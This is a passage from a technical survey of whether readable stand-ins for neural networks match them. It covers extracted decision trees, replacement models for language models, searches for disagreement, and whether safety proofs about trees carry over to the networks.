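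Studies with human readers are expensive, so Kohler and colleagues used running time and file size as stand-ins for these two kinds of effort and checked them against earlier user studies. Those studies had found that trees were easier for people to understand than models built from equations, and that size mattered too. The measurements agreed with these findings only after the team rewrote every policy as plain step-by-step code. Before that, policies of the same type got almost the same scores whatever their size, because standard software hides most of the work. The team also found that the number of inputs was the best predictor of how long a good policy took to run, so a task with many inputs may have no good policy that is quick to follow.

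These measurements can rank policies, but they can't show the point at which a policy stops being readable. They also don't account for what the tests mean. Ringer and Tokic, who count leaves, acknowledge that a larger tree may be easier to read than a smaller one if its inputs are easier to understand. Replacing "s[2]" with "pole_angle" makes a policy easier to read, but the policy would count as less readable under a file-size measure because the name is longer.

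### Pruning protects the return

Ringer and Tokic start with a large extracted tree and cut it down. Their most successful method runs the tree, counts how often it visits each node, and removes the least visited nodes in batches. After each cut, it runs the smaller tree and applies what they call a non-inferiority test, which accepts the cut only if the return is at least

min( max(previous return − Δ, floor), starting return − Δ )

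Δ is the largest loss of return allowed in one step, and the floor is the lowest return allowed overall. For example, take a starting return of 200, a Δ of 10 and a floor of 160. The first smaller tree must score at least 190. If it scores 191, the next must score at least 181. Later trees can score lower still, down to 160, so the return can fall by a fifth even though no single step loses more than 10.

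The rule compares averages, which can be noisy. In one lunar-landing task, trees with 33, 32 and 31 leaves averaged 194, 206 and 168 points, and scores varied by roughly 90 to 160 points around those averages. In medicine, a non-inferiority trial has to show that a loss larger than the margin is unlikely, so an average above a threshold isn't enough. Still, the method cut the original tree from 1,024 leaves to 32, while its return fell from 90% of the network's to 78%.

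The test doesn't protect fidelity. The network's actions aren't used after the first tree is fitted, and Ringer and Tokic don't report how often the pruned trees agree with the network. Suppose a large tree has correctly copied the cart-pole fault described earlier, pushing right at the right-hand end of the track. That branch is rarely visited, so it would be considered for removal early, and removing it may even raise the return. The test would accept the cut, and the tree would no longer show the fault. The visit counts also come from the tree's own runs, so a branch that the tree rarely uses may cover states that the network visits often.

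One of their steps, merging neighbouring leaves that have the same action, is safe for either purpose because it makes the tree smaller without changing any decision.

Green and Sheppard prune trees that predict the network's Q-values. They remove a group of leaves if the node above it predicts those values better on fresh data. On cart-pole, mountain car and a swinging-chain task, pruning brought the predictions closer to the network's or made little difference, while its effect on play was mixed or negligible. Ringer and Tokic's procedure could work similarly if its acceptance rule used agreement on the network's own states instead of return. It would also need a separate limit for rare states, such as the end of the track, because losing them would barely change the average.

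## Does agreement hold in situations that were not tested?

A test can miss a disagreement between the two policies at the end of the track, because the cart is rarely there. Other states that matter to a user may be just as rare, or may occur only after conditions change.

### What a random sample misses

The researchers who extracted a tree for each agent in a team tested the trees on 20,000 recorded decisions. Suppose that some condition, such as two agents approaching the same target from opposite sides, arises once in 100,000 states. The chance that 20,000 independent test states include it at least once is

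1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^20,000 ≈ 18%

So there is an 82% chance that the test contains no evidence about the condition. A test needs about 300,000 states to have a 95% chance of including it, and a single mismatch would still leave agreement at 99.9997%, which most people would round to 100%.

If a test finds no disagreement in n independent states, it shows with 95% confidence only that the policies disagree in less than about 3/n of states. This is because policies that disagree in a share p of states have a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ of showing no disagreement, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. For 20,000 states the limit is 0.015%, or about one state in 6,700. A controller that acts ten times a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour, so it could match the neural policy in every tested state and still disagree with it about five times an hour.

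Both calculations assume that test states are drawn independently, but recorded states come in episodes. A cart-pole hardly changes from one step to the next, so 20,000 states from 100 episodes contain much less information than 20,000 states from separate episodes. If the cart has a sticky wheel throughout one episode in 500, sticky-wheel states make up 0.2% of all states, and an independent sample of 20,000 would include about 40 of them. But 100 episodes have only an 18% chance of including one with a sticky wheel. Using the number of episodes as n is safer. If 100 episodes contain no disagreement, up to about 3% of all episodes could still contain one.

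Gallego (2026) reports a much larger check in *Continuation-Guided LLM Evolution of Program Policies and Goal Compilers in Craftax*. Coding agents had written a program that plays Craftax, a survival game that allows 100,000 actions per episode. The agents then split the program into fixed machinery, such as map memory and crafting skills, and 149 ordered rules that hold most of the strategy. To check whether the split changed the program's behavior, Gallego recorded the action and skill that the unsplit program chose at every decision, then ran the new version in the same game worlds. An episode failed at the first mismatch. The game is deterministic once the world is fixed, so both versions faced the same situations until a mismatch occurred. The two versions matched on all 15,564,565 decisions across 320 worlds.

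If the decisions were independent, this would put the rate of disagreement below about one in five million. But the coding agents could run 64 of the worlds while they worked, so the fair evidence comes from the 256 worlds they never saw. Those results suggest that fewer than about 1.2% of worlds contain a mismatch. Gallego rightly calls the result an empirical check. The rules for the last floor of the game have been tested even less, because the program reaches it in only about half of its games.

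It also compares a program with a version rewritten by coding agents, which had to keep every action the same. Testing a small tree fitted to a neural network will normally reveal some disagreements, which leaves open how many more there are in situations that were not tested.

### When the inputs change

These limits apply only under the conditions tested. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) studied what happens under other conditions, using small transformers, the type of network behind language models, rather than policies. They simplified one part of a trained network to make it easier to study, put the simplified part back, and compared the predictions of the original and simplified networks on familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

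The networks' main task was to close brackets in the right order, as in "([]{})". There were 20 types of bracket, and the 200,000 training sentences nested them up to ten deep. Each network had two layers with one attention head each. An attention head is a component that selects which earlier symbols to draw information from. It computes a list of numbers called the query for the current position and another list called the key for each earlier position, then gives the most weight to the positions whose keys best match the query. In the trained networks, the first layer computed how deeply nested each position was, and the second used this depth to find the most recent bracket that was still open.

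Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer's attention in three ways:

- **Projection** keeps only the few directions along which the keys and queries vary most.
- **Clustering** replaces each key and query with the nearest of a limited set of typical values.
- **One-hot attention** puts all the weight on the single best-matching position.

Projection and clustering depend on data, because the directions and the typical values came from 1,000 training sequences. One-hot attention needs no data.

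The first test used bracket patterns from training, with different types of bracket filled in. On these, a projection onto four dimensions gave the same prediction as the original network almost 100% of the time. On patterns that had not appeared in training, the original network was still almost perfect, but the four-dimensional version diverged from it considerably. Anyone who had tested only familiar patterns would have concluded that four dimensions captured what the network does.

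The original networks were less accurate on sentences nested more than ten deep, where they got about 75% of the scored brackets right. A projection onto eight dimensions made broadly similar errors overall, but did badly at depths 11 and 12, where the original succeeded. One-hot attention matched the original closely on every test set except the deeper sentences, where it was slightly more accurate.

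A simplified model can therefore generalise either worse or better than the network it describes. People who studied the projection would expect the network to fail on new patterns that it handles well. With the one-hot version, they would expect the network to handle deep nesting slightly better than it does, which is the more dangerous mistake when deciding whether to keep using the network. As a replacement for the network, however, the one-hot version would be a small improvement.

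Friedman and colleagues suggest two possible causes for the failures on new patterns. The training sequences may have lacked features that matter in the new ones, in which case fitting the simplification to a wider range of inputs should help. Alternatively, some important features may vary little in the network's representations. A projection keeps whatever varies most, so it drops these features even if the network depends on them in unfamiliar cases, and more data would not necessarily fix that. The errors offer some support for this second explanation, because the simplified versions kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, and lost finer distinctions.

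The researchers then tried larger networks that predict the next character of computer code. They trained the networks on Java functions and tested them on functions in Java, JavaScript, PHP and Go. When they simplified a single attention head by projection, the network matched the original more often on Java than on the other languages. Deeper nesting within Java made no visible difference, perhaps because code written by people contains other clues to which bracket comes next. The gap between Java and the other languages was widest where the network had to do something exact, such as repeat a name from earlier in the function. Simplifying one head that seems to do this copying cut the match on repeated words to 75% in Java and to as low as 61% in a language not used in training.

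These experiments changed only one component at a time and left the rest of the network in place. Friedman and colleagues expect that simplifying several components together might produce larger gaps. An extracted tree replaces the whole network, so it could introduce more errors.

A tree also puts every state beyond its outermost cutoff into the same leaf. Suppose the cart never went further than 1.5 units from the centre in the recorded episodes, and the tree's last test on position is "if position > 1.2, push left". The tree will also push left at 2.3 units, but the records don't include the network's action there. The same problem can arise inside the tested range if two inputs always rise and fall together, since the tree may test one while the network uses the other.

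### Replacement models for language models

Since 2025, researchers have been building readable stand-ins for much larger networks. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) did this for language models, which alternate attention with blocks of neurons. They trained a cross-layer transcoder to reproduce the output of every neuron block from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of the features correspond to something recognisable, such as mentions of Copenhagen. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. They then replaced all the neuron blocks with the transcoder and called the result a replacement model.

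In one study of an 18-layer language model, the largest replacement, with 10 million features, predicted the same next token (a word or part of a word) as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so the figure leaves out the easy cases. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still puts the match at about 50% under complete replacement.

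The match can be much higher on narrower inputs. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, report a 98.7% match for a small language model on prompts about what a chatbot should store in its memory. These prompts follow a few fixed templates, and the method copies the original's attention patterns instead of letting the replacement compute its own. The two percentages are therefore hard to compare, but a reader who saw only the 98.7% figure could badly misjudge how well a replacement would match the original on ordinary text.

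The match on ordinary text is low partly because, as in plain imitation, the transcoder trains on the original model's inputs but in use receives inputs altered by its own earlier errors. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) shows how these errors build up in a 12-layer image classifier. Replacing the processing of image patches in the last two layers changed 2.5% of the predictions, while replacing it in all 12 changed 35.2%.

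Accurate reconstruction of each layer doesn't show that agreement will hold in untested situations either. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found that transcoders reproduced the neuron blocks' outputs better than a cruder method, which keeps only the most active neurons and adds a trained linear correction. Yet the cruder method gave predictions closer to the original model's. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that every replacement layer accounts for more than 60% of the variation in the original layer's output on randomly sampled data. This figure doesn't measure how often a network with all its layers replaced would choose the same move as the original.

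### How error terms force a match

Because the plain replacement model is so often wrong, Ameisen and colleagues use a corrected version to study a particular prompt. They run the original model on the prompt, copy its attention patterns, and measure the difference between the transcoder's output and the original's at each layer. They then add that difference back as an error term, so the corrected model's outputs match the original's exactly on that prompt.

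Suppose one layer's correct output is 10 and the transcoder gives 7. An error term of 3 brings the total to 10. If the transcoder had given 0, an error term of 10 would have produced the same total, so the exact match is no evidence that the features explain anything. On another prompt, the correct output might be 12 and the transcoder's output 8. Keeping the old error term would give 11, which is wrong, and computing a new one requires running the original model on that prompt. The corrected model therefore can't predict what the original will do on a new prompt.

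It is more useful to measure how much of the result passes through the features and how much through the error terms. Ameisen and colleagues use two scores for this. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that they can trace through features all the way back to the prompt. The completeness score is less strict and gives partial credit when features supply most of the input to an important step. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which describes open software for building transcoders, reports a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness score of about 0.95 for two small language models. Neither score measures how often the outputs match, so 0.95 does not mean 95% agreement.

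*Circuit-Diff* (2026) measured these scores after editing one fact in a language model and keeping the old transcoder. On prompts about the edited fact, the replacement score fell by about 0.3, but the completeness score fell by only about 0.06. On prompts about neighbouring facts, neither score changed much. The error terms accounted for what the features no longer explained, so someone who checked only the more lenient completeness score, or only the neighbouring facts, might not have noticed the mismatch.

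Unusual prompts can have the same effect without any editing. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malicious software, using scrambled spelling and capitalization, and it refused. When they tried to trace the refusal back through the scrambled words, they found almost only error terms. This is a problem for safety work, where strange inputs are often the ones people most want explained.

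They also altered features in both the corrected model and the original and compared the effects, to test whether the two respond to changes in the same way. One layer later, the effects were fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The differences grew considerably over further layers. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) argue that it is hard to use such stand-ins to predict how the network will behave on a new kind of data, because they are a different kind of function from the network.

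### Searching for disagreement

Researchers can search for disagreements instead of waiting for one to turn up in a random sample. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, built their extraction method around such a search. A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates an internal list of numbers after each. Their network accepted or rejected each sequence, for example according to whether its brackets balanced. The readable version was a finite automaton, which has a limited number of states and a fixed rule for moving between them as it reads each symbol.

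They used a classic learning algorithm called L\*, which asks two kinds of question. It asks whether the network accepts a particular sequence, and running the network answers that. It also asks whether a proposed automaton matches the network everywhere and, if not, for a counterexample. Nobody can answer that exactly in general, so Weiss and colleagues approximated it:

1. Group the network's internal states into a few coarse regions, and treat the regions as the states of a second automaton.
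2. Compare the two automata until they disagree about some sequence. At least one of them must be wrong about the network.
3. Run the network on that sequence.
4. If the proposed automaton was wrong, return the sequence as a counterexample, and L\* proposes a better automaton. If the second automaton was wrong, divide one of its regions and compare again.

Every counterexample found this way is genuine, because the network itself has settled it.

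The guided search did much better than random sampling. One network had learned to recognise balanced brackets mixed with letters, and classified all of its roughly 44,600 training sequences correctly. Within a 400-second limit, random sampling found two counterexamples, and the resulting automaton agreed with the network on 87.1% of the training sequences. The guided search found ten, each in under 11 seconds, and its automaton agreed with the network on 99.98%. Most of the ten extended the automaton to one more level of nesting. One was an unbalanced sequence that the network wrongly accepted, an error that could not be seen from its training accuracy.

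Another network had learned to recognise simple email addresses, with 100% accuracy on 40,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples. Within seconds, the search found that the network also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random sampling found nothing new in 400 seconds. Weiss and colleagues never extracted a good automaton from it, but the search still exposed the network's faults.

A search that finds no disagreement does not prove that the two models match. In one of 54 further experiments, the procedure accepted a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly, because the coarse version of the network happened to agree with the automaton.

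Cart-pole's inputs are continuous numbers rather than symbols, so a search there needs other tools. One is a solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of constraints. Take the earlier network that pushes right when angle + velocity is above 0, and the two-test tree that pushes right whenever the angle is above 1/3. For that leaf of the tree, the solver looks for a state with

angle > 1/3 and angle + velocity ≤ 0

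An angle of 0.4 and a velocity of −0.5 satisfy both conditions, so the policies disagree in that state. The solver repeats this check for every leaf. If it shows that no leaf contains a disagreement, it has proved that the policies agree in all states, not just in a sample of them.

The constraints are harder to handle for real networks, but small networks can be manageable. In a common design, each unit outputs zero below a threshold, and its output increases linearly above it. A single layer of 30 such units with four inputs divides the state space into at most 31,931 regions, and within each region the network's output is a linear function of its inputs. Deeper networks can have far more regions. The solver may also return states that never occur, such as a cart at the far left of the track moving left at a speed it could not have reached by then, so someone has to add constraints that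 exclude impossible states or check each answer in the simulator.

A less demanding method is to test states near the points where either policy changes its action. In the example of the diagonal and the staircase, every disagreement lies between the two boundaries, so states close to them are much more likely to reveal a disagreement. Many of these disagreements will be harmless, so testers can rank them by how much each one reduces the return. This method will miss disagreements in regions where nobody knew there was a boundary.

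In *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation*, Hasan (2026) trained small language models to imitate larger ones and compared two ways of choosing the training prompts. Choosing prompts on which the small and large models disagreed did not consistently work better than sampling at random within each category of prompt. This result concerns training rather than testing, but it is a reason to combine a targeted search with states sampled from every part of the track.

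Hasan also proposes that any claim of a match should state the prompts, the number of queries, the computing budget and the kinds of tester that failed to tell the two models apart. This seems like good practice for policies too, because "no disagreement found" is stronger evidence after a solver has run for a day than after a check of 20,000 random states. A search for disagreements also doesn't measure how often they occur. If half the states it returns are disagreements, the policies don't necessarily disagree half the time.

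Bushnaq and colleagues include the search in training. They split the weights of a small language model into many simple parts, only a few of which should matter for any given input. If the other parts don't matter, removing any combination of them should leave the output unchanged. Earlier versions of the method removed parts at random, while theirs searches for the removals that change the output most and trains the parts to withstand them.

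### Passive records and probes

Sometimes the investigator can't choose the states. In *RevengeBench* (2026), Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues asked twelve language models to reconstruct 75 hidden programs across five games, including poker and a snake game. The models couldn't put a program in a situation of their choice. They could only watch it play and write probes, which are opponents designed to draw it into revealing situations. Each attempt had five rounds, and each round included 20 recorded games and up to five probes.

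The score measures how closely the reconstruction's actions match the hidden program's in new games, with partial credit for near misses such as a bet of 90 chips instead of 100. It is the share of the starting program's error that the model removed. The best model removed 72% and the weakest 34%. Some models reproduced a few programs almost exactly.

Rahmani and colleagues ran four of the models with and without probes. Probes helped in 16 of the 20 combinations of model and game, but mostly by a little. DeepSeek v4 Pro gained the most. Its average error fell from 0.26 to 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, while GPT-5's fell from 0.16 to 0.15. The other two models gained almost nothing on average, and GPT-5.4-mini did worse with probes in the snake game (0.32, up from 0.21). The design of the probes seems to explain much of the difference between models. GPT-5 wrote an opponent that avoided walls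 and stayed alive, so that the hidden program would face more varied situations, while GPT-5.4-mini often submitted opponents that stood still.

These results may understate how much probes can help in rare situations. The new games drew opponents from the same pool as the recorded games, so a model that used a probe to learn how the program behaves in an unusual position would score little higher for it. Rahmani and colleagues acknowledge that their score covers only the states that came up, and that rare or deliberately provoked states may matter out of proportion to how often they occur.

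Someone extracting a decision tree from their own network has a much easier job, because they can set the cart's position to 2.3 units, choose any speed, and see at once which way the network pushes.

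## Does a proof about the readable policy hold for the network?

Engineers often want a guarantee about a controller, such as that the pole it balances will never fall, and no number of tests can provide one. A solver can sometimes prove such a guarantee for a decision tree in a few seconds. Researchers have therefore extracted trees from networks, proved that the trees are safe, and asked whether the result also holds for the networks.

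### Why trees are easier to check

A tree divides the possible states into boxes, one for each leaf, and takes a single action throughout each box. A solver can therefore cover infinitely many states by checking one box at a time. For example, the cart-pole rule printed earlier pushes right when the pole's velocity is at least −0.286 and its angle is at least −0.071. When both are 0, the nearest states in which the rule pushes left have an angle just below −0.071, so sensor errors smaller than 0.071 can't change the action.

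Bastani and colleagues ran this calculation on their 769-node *Pong* tree in five states, and each took under 3 seconds. They then ran Reluplex, at the time a leading tool for checking networks, on a *Pong* network in the same states. Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of them and had not finished the fifth after an hour. The much larger tree that DAgger produced took 36 to 40 seconds per state, so larger trees also take longer to check.

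Networks are slower to check because their units divide the states into a huge number of regions, and a solver may have to consider them all. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) explain in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that the problem is NP-hard. This means every known exact method can take exponentially longer as the network grows.

### What a proof covers

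A proof about whole episodes needs a model of the environment as well as the policy. Suppose a controller has to keep a marker between −1 and 1 on a line, and each step moves the marker 0.6 to the left or right. A decision tree moves it left if its position is above 0, and right otherwise. A left move from between 0 and 1 ends between −0.6 and 0.4, and a right move from between −1 and 0 ends between −0.4 and 0.6. Both ranges lie within −1 and 1, so the marker stays within those limits however long the episode lasts.

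A network could copy this tree everywhere except between 0.99 and 1, where it moves the marker right and off the end. If the starting position is random, it fails this way in 0.5% of episodes. In all the others, the marker stays within 0.6 of the centre after the first step, so over 200-step episodes the two policies agree on more than 99.99% of decisions. Despite this agreement, the proof is correct for the tree but does not hold for the network.

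Even for the tree, a proof holds only for the physics, starting states and length of time it covers. Bastani and colleagues proved in 1.5 seconds that their cart-pole tree keeps the pole up, but only for the first 10 of an episode's 200 steps, from the usual starting states, and with a simplified linear version of the physics.

*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) shows how much can go wrong after step 10. They used VIPER to extract 21 new cart-pole trees from networks and tried to prove each one safe for 200 steps. Their method starts with a box of all starting states and cuts it along the tree's cutoffs, so that each piece has one action. For each piece, it calculates a box containing every state reachable at the next step, then repeats the process. If no box includes a fallen pole or a cart off the track, the tree is safe.

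None of the 21 trees passed. The boxes are slightly too large, so a failed check can be a false alarm. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) stress in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* that failing to certify a controller doesn't show it is unsafe. But König and colleagues found actual starting states that led to failure for 20 of the trees. Three of the 21 had nearly perfect returns and passed the 10-step check. One of those three failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starts, so a test of 1,000 episodes would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of finding a failure.

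### The toy *Pong* counterexample

Bastani and colleagues' most complete proof is about a simplified *Pong* with a wall in place of the opponent. The player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen and loses if the ball gets past it. A network trained on this game scored the maximum of 250 in all 50 test games. VIPER extracted a 31-node tree that also played perfectly.

To prove that the tree never loses, they only had to show that a ball starting in the top half of the screen always gets back there within 40 steps, because the same argument then applies again. They wrote the game and the tree as a set of linear conditions and used a solver to search for a starting state from which the ball does not return in that time.

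The solver found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the readable policy can swing the paddle back and forth and miss the ball. The network did not have this failure, but Bastani and colleagues add that they had no way of knowing whether it had others.

They found two ways to fix the problem. One was to add a test at the top of the tree that chooses a safer action in the troublesome region. The other was to make the paddle slightly longer, which changes the game rather than the policy. With either fix, the solver proved in under 5 seconds that the tree never loses. This is a strong reason to let the repaired tree play, but it is no evidence about the network, which went through neither the repair nor the proof and may have faults that the tree lacks.

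### Safe programs from unsafe networks

That second possibility is common in practice. In *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019) extracted short programs from networks for 15 control tasks, including cart-pole, a quadcopter and lines of self-driving cars. They proved every program safe for episodes of any length, then ran each network 1,000 times. In 8 of the 15 tasks, the network broke the safety rule in between 8 and 371 runs.

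One task was to keep a pendulum within 23 degrees of upright. The program has three branches, each a formula that multiplies the angle and the speed by fixed numbers. The program is provably safe, but the network it came from let the pendulum swing too far in 60 of 1,000 runs.

These programs were likely to be safer than their networks, because the fitting process rewarded similarity to the network but heavily penalised unsafe states. If a program failed the safety check, the method kept searching until it found one that passed. Zhu and colleagues say that a safety proof for the program does not automatically extend to the network. They also suggest that people can read the program to understand the network. Relying on the program for this is risky in these eight tasks, because it leaves out the behaviour that makes the network dangerous.

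### A team of drones

*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, by Farooq and Iqbal, is the most ambitious attempt to extend a proof about a readable policy to the neural policy it replaces. In their main experiment, five simulated drones fly over a 20 × 20 grid and try to reach three targets within 200 steps. Each drone has its own neural policy and can send short messages to nearby drones.

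Farooq and Iqbal fitted a tree of about 1,800 tests to each drone's policy. Trees that used only the drones' 14 raw inputs matched 78.2% of the networks' decisions. Adding features such as the distance to the nearest target and the messages received raised this to 97.9%.

They then wrote 18 requirements, such as at most a 1% chance of collision per episode. To test whether the trees met them, they used a model checker, which works through every state the system can reach and computes the exact probability of an event. The trees met 16 of the requirements, including all five about safety. They failed the ones about capturing all three targets in time and dividing up roles.

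Farooq and Iqbal first tried to extend these results to the networks using the bound Hε discussed earlier, the number of steps times the rate of disagreement. With 200 steps and 2.1% disagreement, the upper bound on the networks' chance of collision is about 4.2, which they rightly call vacuous.

The bound should be even higher, because 2.1% is the rate for one drone's decisions. Five drones together make 1,000 decisions in a full episode, so the sum is about 21. For the bound to guarantee that the networks' chance of collision is under 1%, the trees could disagree with the networks only about once in 143,000 decisions.

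The case for transfer therefore rests on simulation. Farooq and Iqbal ran the networks for 10,000 episodes and compared the results with the calculations for the trees:

| Event in an episode | Required | Trees (calculated) | Networks (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones collide | at most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% ± 0.09 |
| A drone crosses the boundary | at most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% ± 0.26 |
| Drones keep their distance throughout | at least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% ± 0.29 |
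| At least one target captured | at least 95% | 97.8% | 98.4% ± 0.25 |
| All three targets captured | at least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% ± 0.98 |
| Coordinated capture | at least 75% | 82.4% | 86.1% ± 0.68 |

The safety figures are close, and the trees and networks get the same verdict in every row. The networks do better throughout, so the trees' figures here overstate the networks' risk. Part of the reason may be that the model checker analysed modified trees, in which Farooq and Iqbal made each leaf occasionally take a random action to allow for disagreement with the network. Without that randomness, the calculated chance of collision falls to 0.25% and the chance of crossing the boundary to 1.9%, both closer to the networks' results.

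The other difference from the trees is harder to assess. Checking five drones together would take too much computation, so Farooq and Iqbal checked two at a time and replaced the rest with random processes estimated from 1,000 simulated episodes. The calculation is exact only for this approximate model of the team. They acknowledge this and do not claim that the approximations err on the safe side.

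They also found that about 68% of the disagreements between the trees and networks happened in crowded areas and only 7% in states close to a collision, which they offer as the reason the safety figures match so well. That may be right, but they don't report how common near-collision states are, so the 7% doesn't show how often the trees and networks disagree there. If 7% of all states are close to a collision, the disagreement rate there is about 2.1%, the same as everywhere else. If only 1% are, the rate there is nearly 15%.

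### What the proof adds after the simulation

An engineer who plans to fly the drones with their networks could answer the main safety question by simulating the networks, without extracting any trees. With the networks in control, the drones had about 20 collisions in 10,000 episodes. This puts the chance of collision below roughly 0.3% with 95% confidence, well within the 1% limit.

Model checking can calculate the probability of very rare events for the trees, but the result may not help with the networks. If the limit on collisions were one in a million, 10,000 episodes would be far too few to test it, whereas a model checker could still calculate the trees' probability precisely. That figure would be useless for the networks, because they are already known to differ from the trees by about 0.1 percentage points, or one in a thousand, which is a thousand times the limit.

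The model checker can also repeat the calculation for other starting positions without anyone having to fit new trees. All of the results assume random starting positions, and Farooq and Iqbal warn that the results may not hold if the drones start in a cluster or near the boundary. However, nobody has compared the trees with the networks from those positions, and doing so would require simulating the networks again.

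The trees are more helpful for deciding what to simulate. Farooq and Iqbal suggest tracing the branches that lead to collision-prone leaves, which gives small subtrees of 8 to 15 nodes. An engineer could start the networks in the states those branches describe and see whether the drones collide. If the trees control the drones instead of the networks, the calculation is important evidence, though it still depends on the approximations about neighbouring drones.

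### An error in the safety margin

A team of seven drones has 21 pairs that could collide. Farooq and Iqbal add up the pairs' chances of collision and get 0.41%, close to the 0.38% they found in simulation. This sum is a sound upper limit if the chance for each pair is right. To allow for errors, they assume each chance could be off by 0.08 percentage points and multiply by 21 to get 1.68 points. Adding this to 0.41% gives an upper limit of about 2.1%, so their conclusion that the total stays well below 1% does not follow.

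Multiplying the 0.08 points by 21 may be a mistake. The 0.08 points is how much the whole team's collision figure changed in a test that halved the data used to model the neighbouring drones. If it already covers the whole team, it shouldn't be multiplied, and the total would be about 0.49%. But a change seen in one test doesn't establish a worst case.

A similar slip occurs for ten drones, which form 45 pairs. At 0.03% per pair, the total is 1.35%, which is over the 1% limit, but Farooq and Iqbal describe it as approaching the limit. This method could therefore no longer prove ten drones safe, though that wouldn't mean they are unsafe. Farooq and Iqbal propose a more careful method that uses ranges instead of single estimates, and expect it to raise the collision figure for five drones from 0.3% to about 0.8%.

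### Deploying the policy that has the proof

The simplest way to ensure that a proof about the tree applies to the controller in use is to deploy the tree instead of the network. The tree's fidelity to the network then no longer matters for safety.

The network may not even be the best teacher for a tree that must be proved stable. Bastani and colleagues wanted a cart-pole tree that provably brings the pole back to rest after a small disturbance. Neither their network nor the tree extracted from it was stable in this sense, because a perfect score requires only that the pole stay up. So they extracted a new tree from a classical controller designed for stability, and proved that the new tree brings the pole to rest from any state in which all four numbers are within 0.03 of zero.

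König and colleagues use failed proofs to improve a tree. They start with trees trained directly by reinforcement learning, find the states from which each tree fails the check, and train it further from there. On a version of mountain car, 53 of 60 attempts produced a tree that provably reaches the goal from every starting position, and the average return rose. On cart-pole, the average number of steps they could prove safe rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7, but the average return fell from 496 to 423 out of 500, and the checker usually ran out of memory before step 200.

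### Checking the network itself

If the network has to stay in use, engineers can try to verify it directly. This works best for single decisions. A typical requirement is that a robot with an obstacle straight ahead never chooses to go forward, even if its sensor readings are slightly wrong. A verification tool calculates limits on the network's outputs over the whole range of possible readings. If the limits are too loose to show whether the requirement holds, the tool splits the range and recalculates them for each part.

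Some tools also map all the states in which a network makes an unsafe choice. In one aircraft-collision benchmark from the survey by Marzari and colleagues, computing an exact map took 6,352 seconds, while a faster method found about 91% of the unsafe region in 13 seconds.

But checking decisions one at a time can miss danger that builds up. Kresse and colleagues give the example of a car already going too fast to stop before an obstacle. By then every available action is bad, and the mistake happened several steps earlier. Checking whole episodes avoids this problem, but Marzari and colleagues describe scale as the main difficulty, and they list networks with memory and teams of agents as open problems. Farooq and Iqbal train a team of drones using a method for networks with memory, so it is understandable that they turned to trees.

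Another option is to choose a network that is easy to check. Kresse and colleagues use one that converts exactly into a logic circuit and, much like a tree, takes one fixed action in each of a finite number of boxes. When a proof fails, their method changes the action only in particular boxes. The proof applies directly to the controller that will run, so no readable stand-in is needed.

### Building the model from the network's own actions

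An even more direct method works when a task has a limited number of states. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) starts from a model of the environment and queries the network for its action in each state it can reach. Fixing those actions leaves a list of states and the probabilities of moving between them, which a model checker can analyse exactly. The network's internal structure doesn't matter, because the method uses only its outputs.

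In one example, a network has to cross a frozen lake where it slips in a random direction two thirds of the time. The calculation gives an 18% chance that it falls into the water. In another, a taxi's environment has 8,576 states, but the network reaches only 252 of them and never runs out of fuel. Both results are about the network itself, so there is no fidelity gap.

The number of states limits the method. On a laptop with 8 GB of memory, Gross and colleagues could check a task with two moving obstacles on an 11 × 11 grid, which has about 1.8 million states, but not on a 12 × 12 grid, which has nearly 3 million. Cart-pole has infinitely many states, so someone would first have to round the four numbers that describe each state, and the result would apply to the rounded version.

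Farooq and Iqbal say this approach cannot handle drones that communicate. But their own models of two drones have only about 160,000 states each, well within the range that Gross and colleagues managed. It might be possible to replace the trees' actions in those models with the networks', which would remove one source of error. However, each state would have to include everything the networks' actions depend on, including any memory of earlier steps.

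The environment model can still be wrong. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) applies the method to medical decisions and warns that policies verified on its model of patients may not transfer directly to real clinics.

### Letting a verified program override the network

Zhu and colleagues found a way to use a proof about a readable program to protect the network it came from. Along with each program, they calculate a safe region that contains every starting state and no unsafe state, and that the program never leaves. The program and the region together form a shield, which works as follows at every step:

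1. Predict the state that the network's action would lead to.
2. If that state is inside the safe region, carry out the network's action.
3. Otherwise, carry out the program's action.

In the earlier example of the marker on a line, the whole line from −1 to 1 is a safe region for the tree. When the marker is at 0.995, the network's action would move it to 1.595. That is outside the region, so the shield moves it left to 0.395 instead. This check prevents the network from ever pushing the marker off the end.

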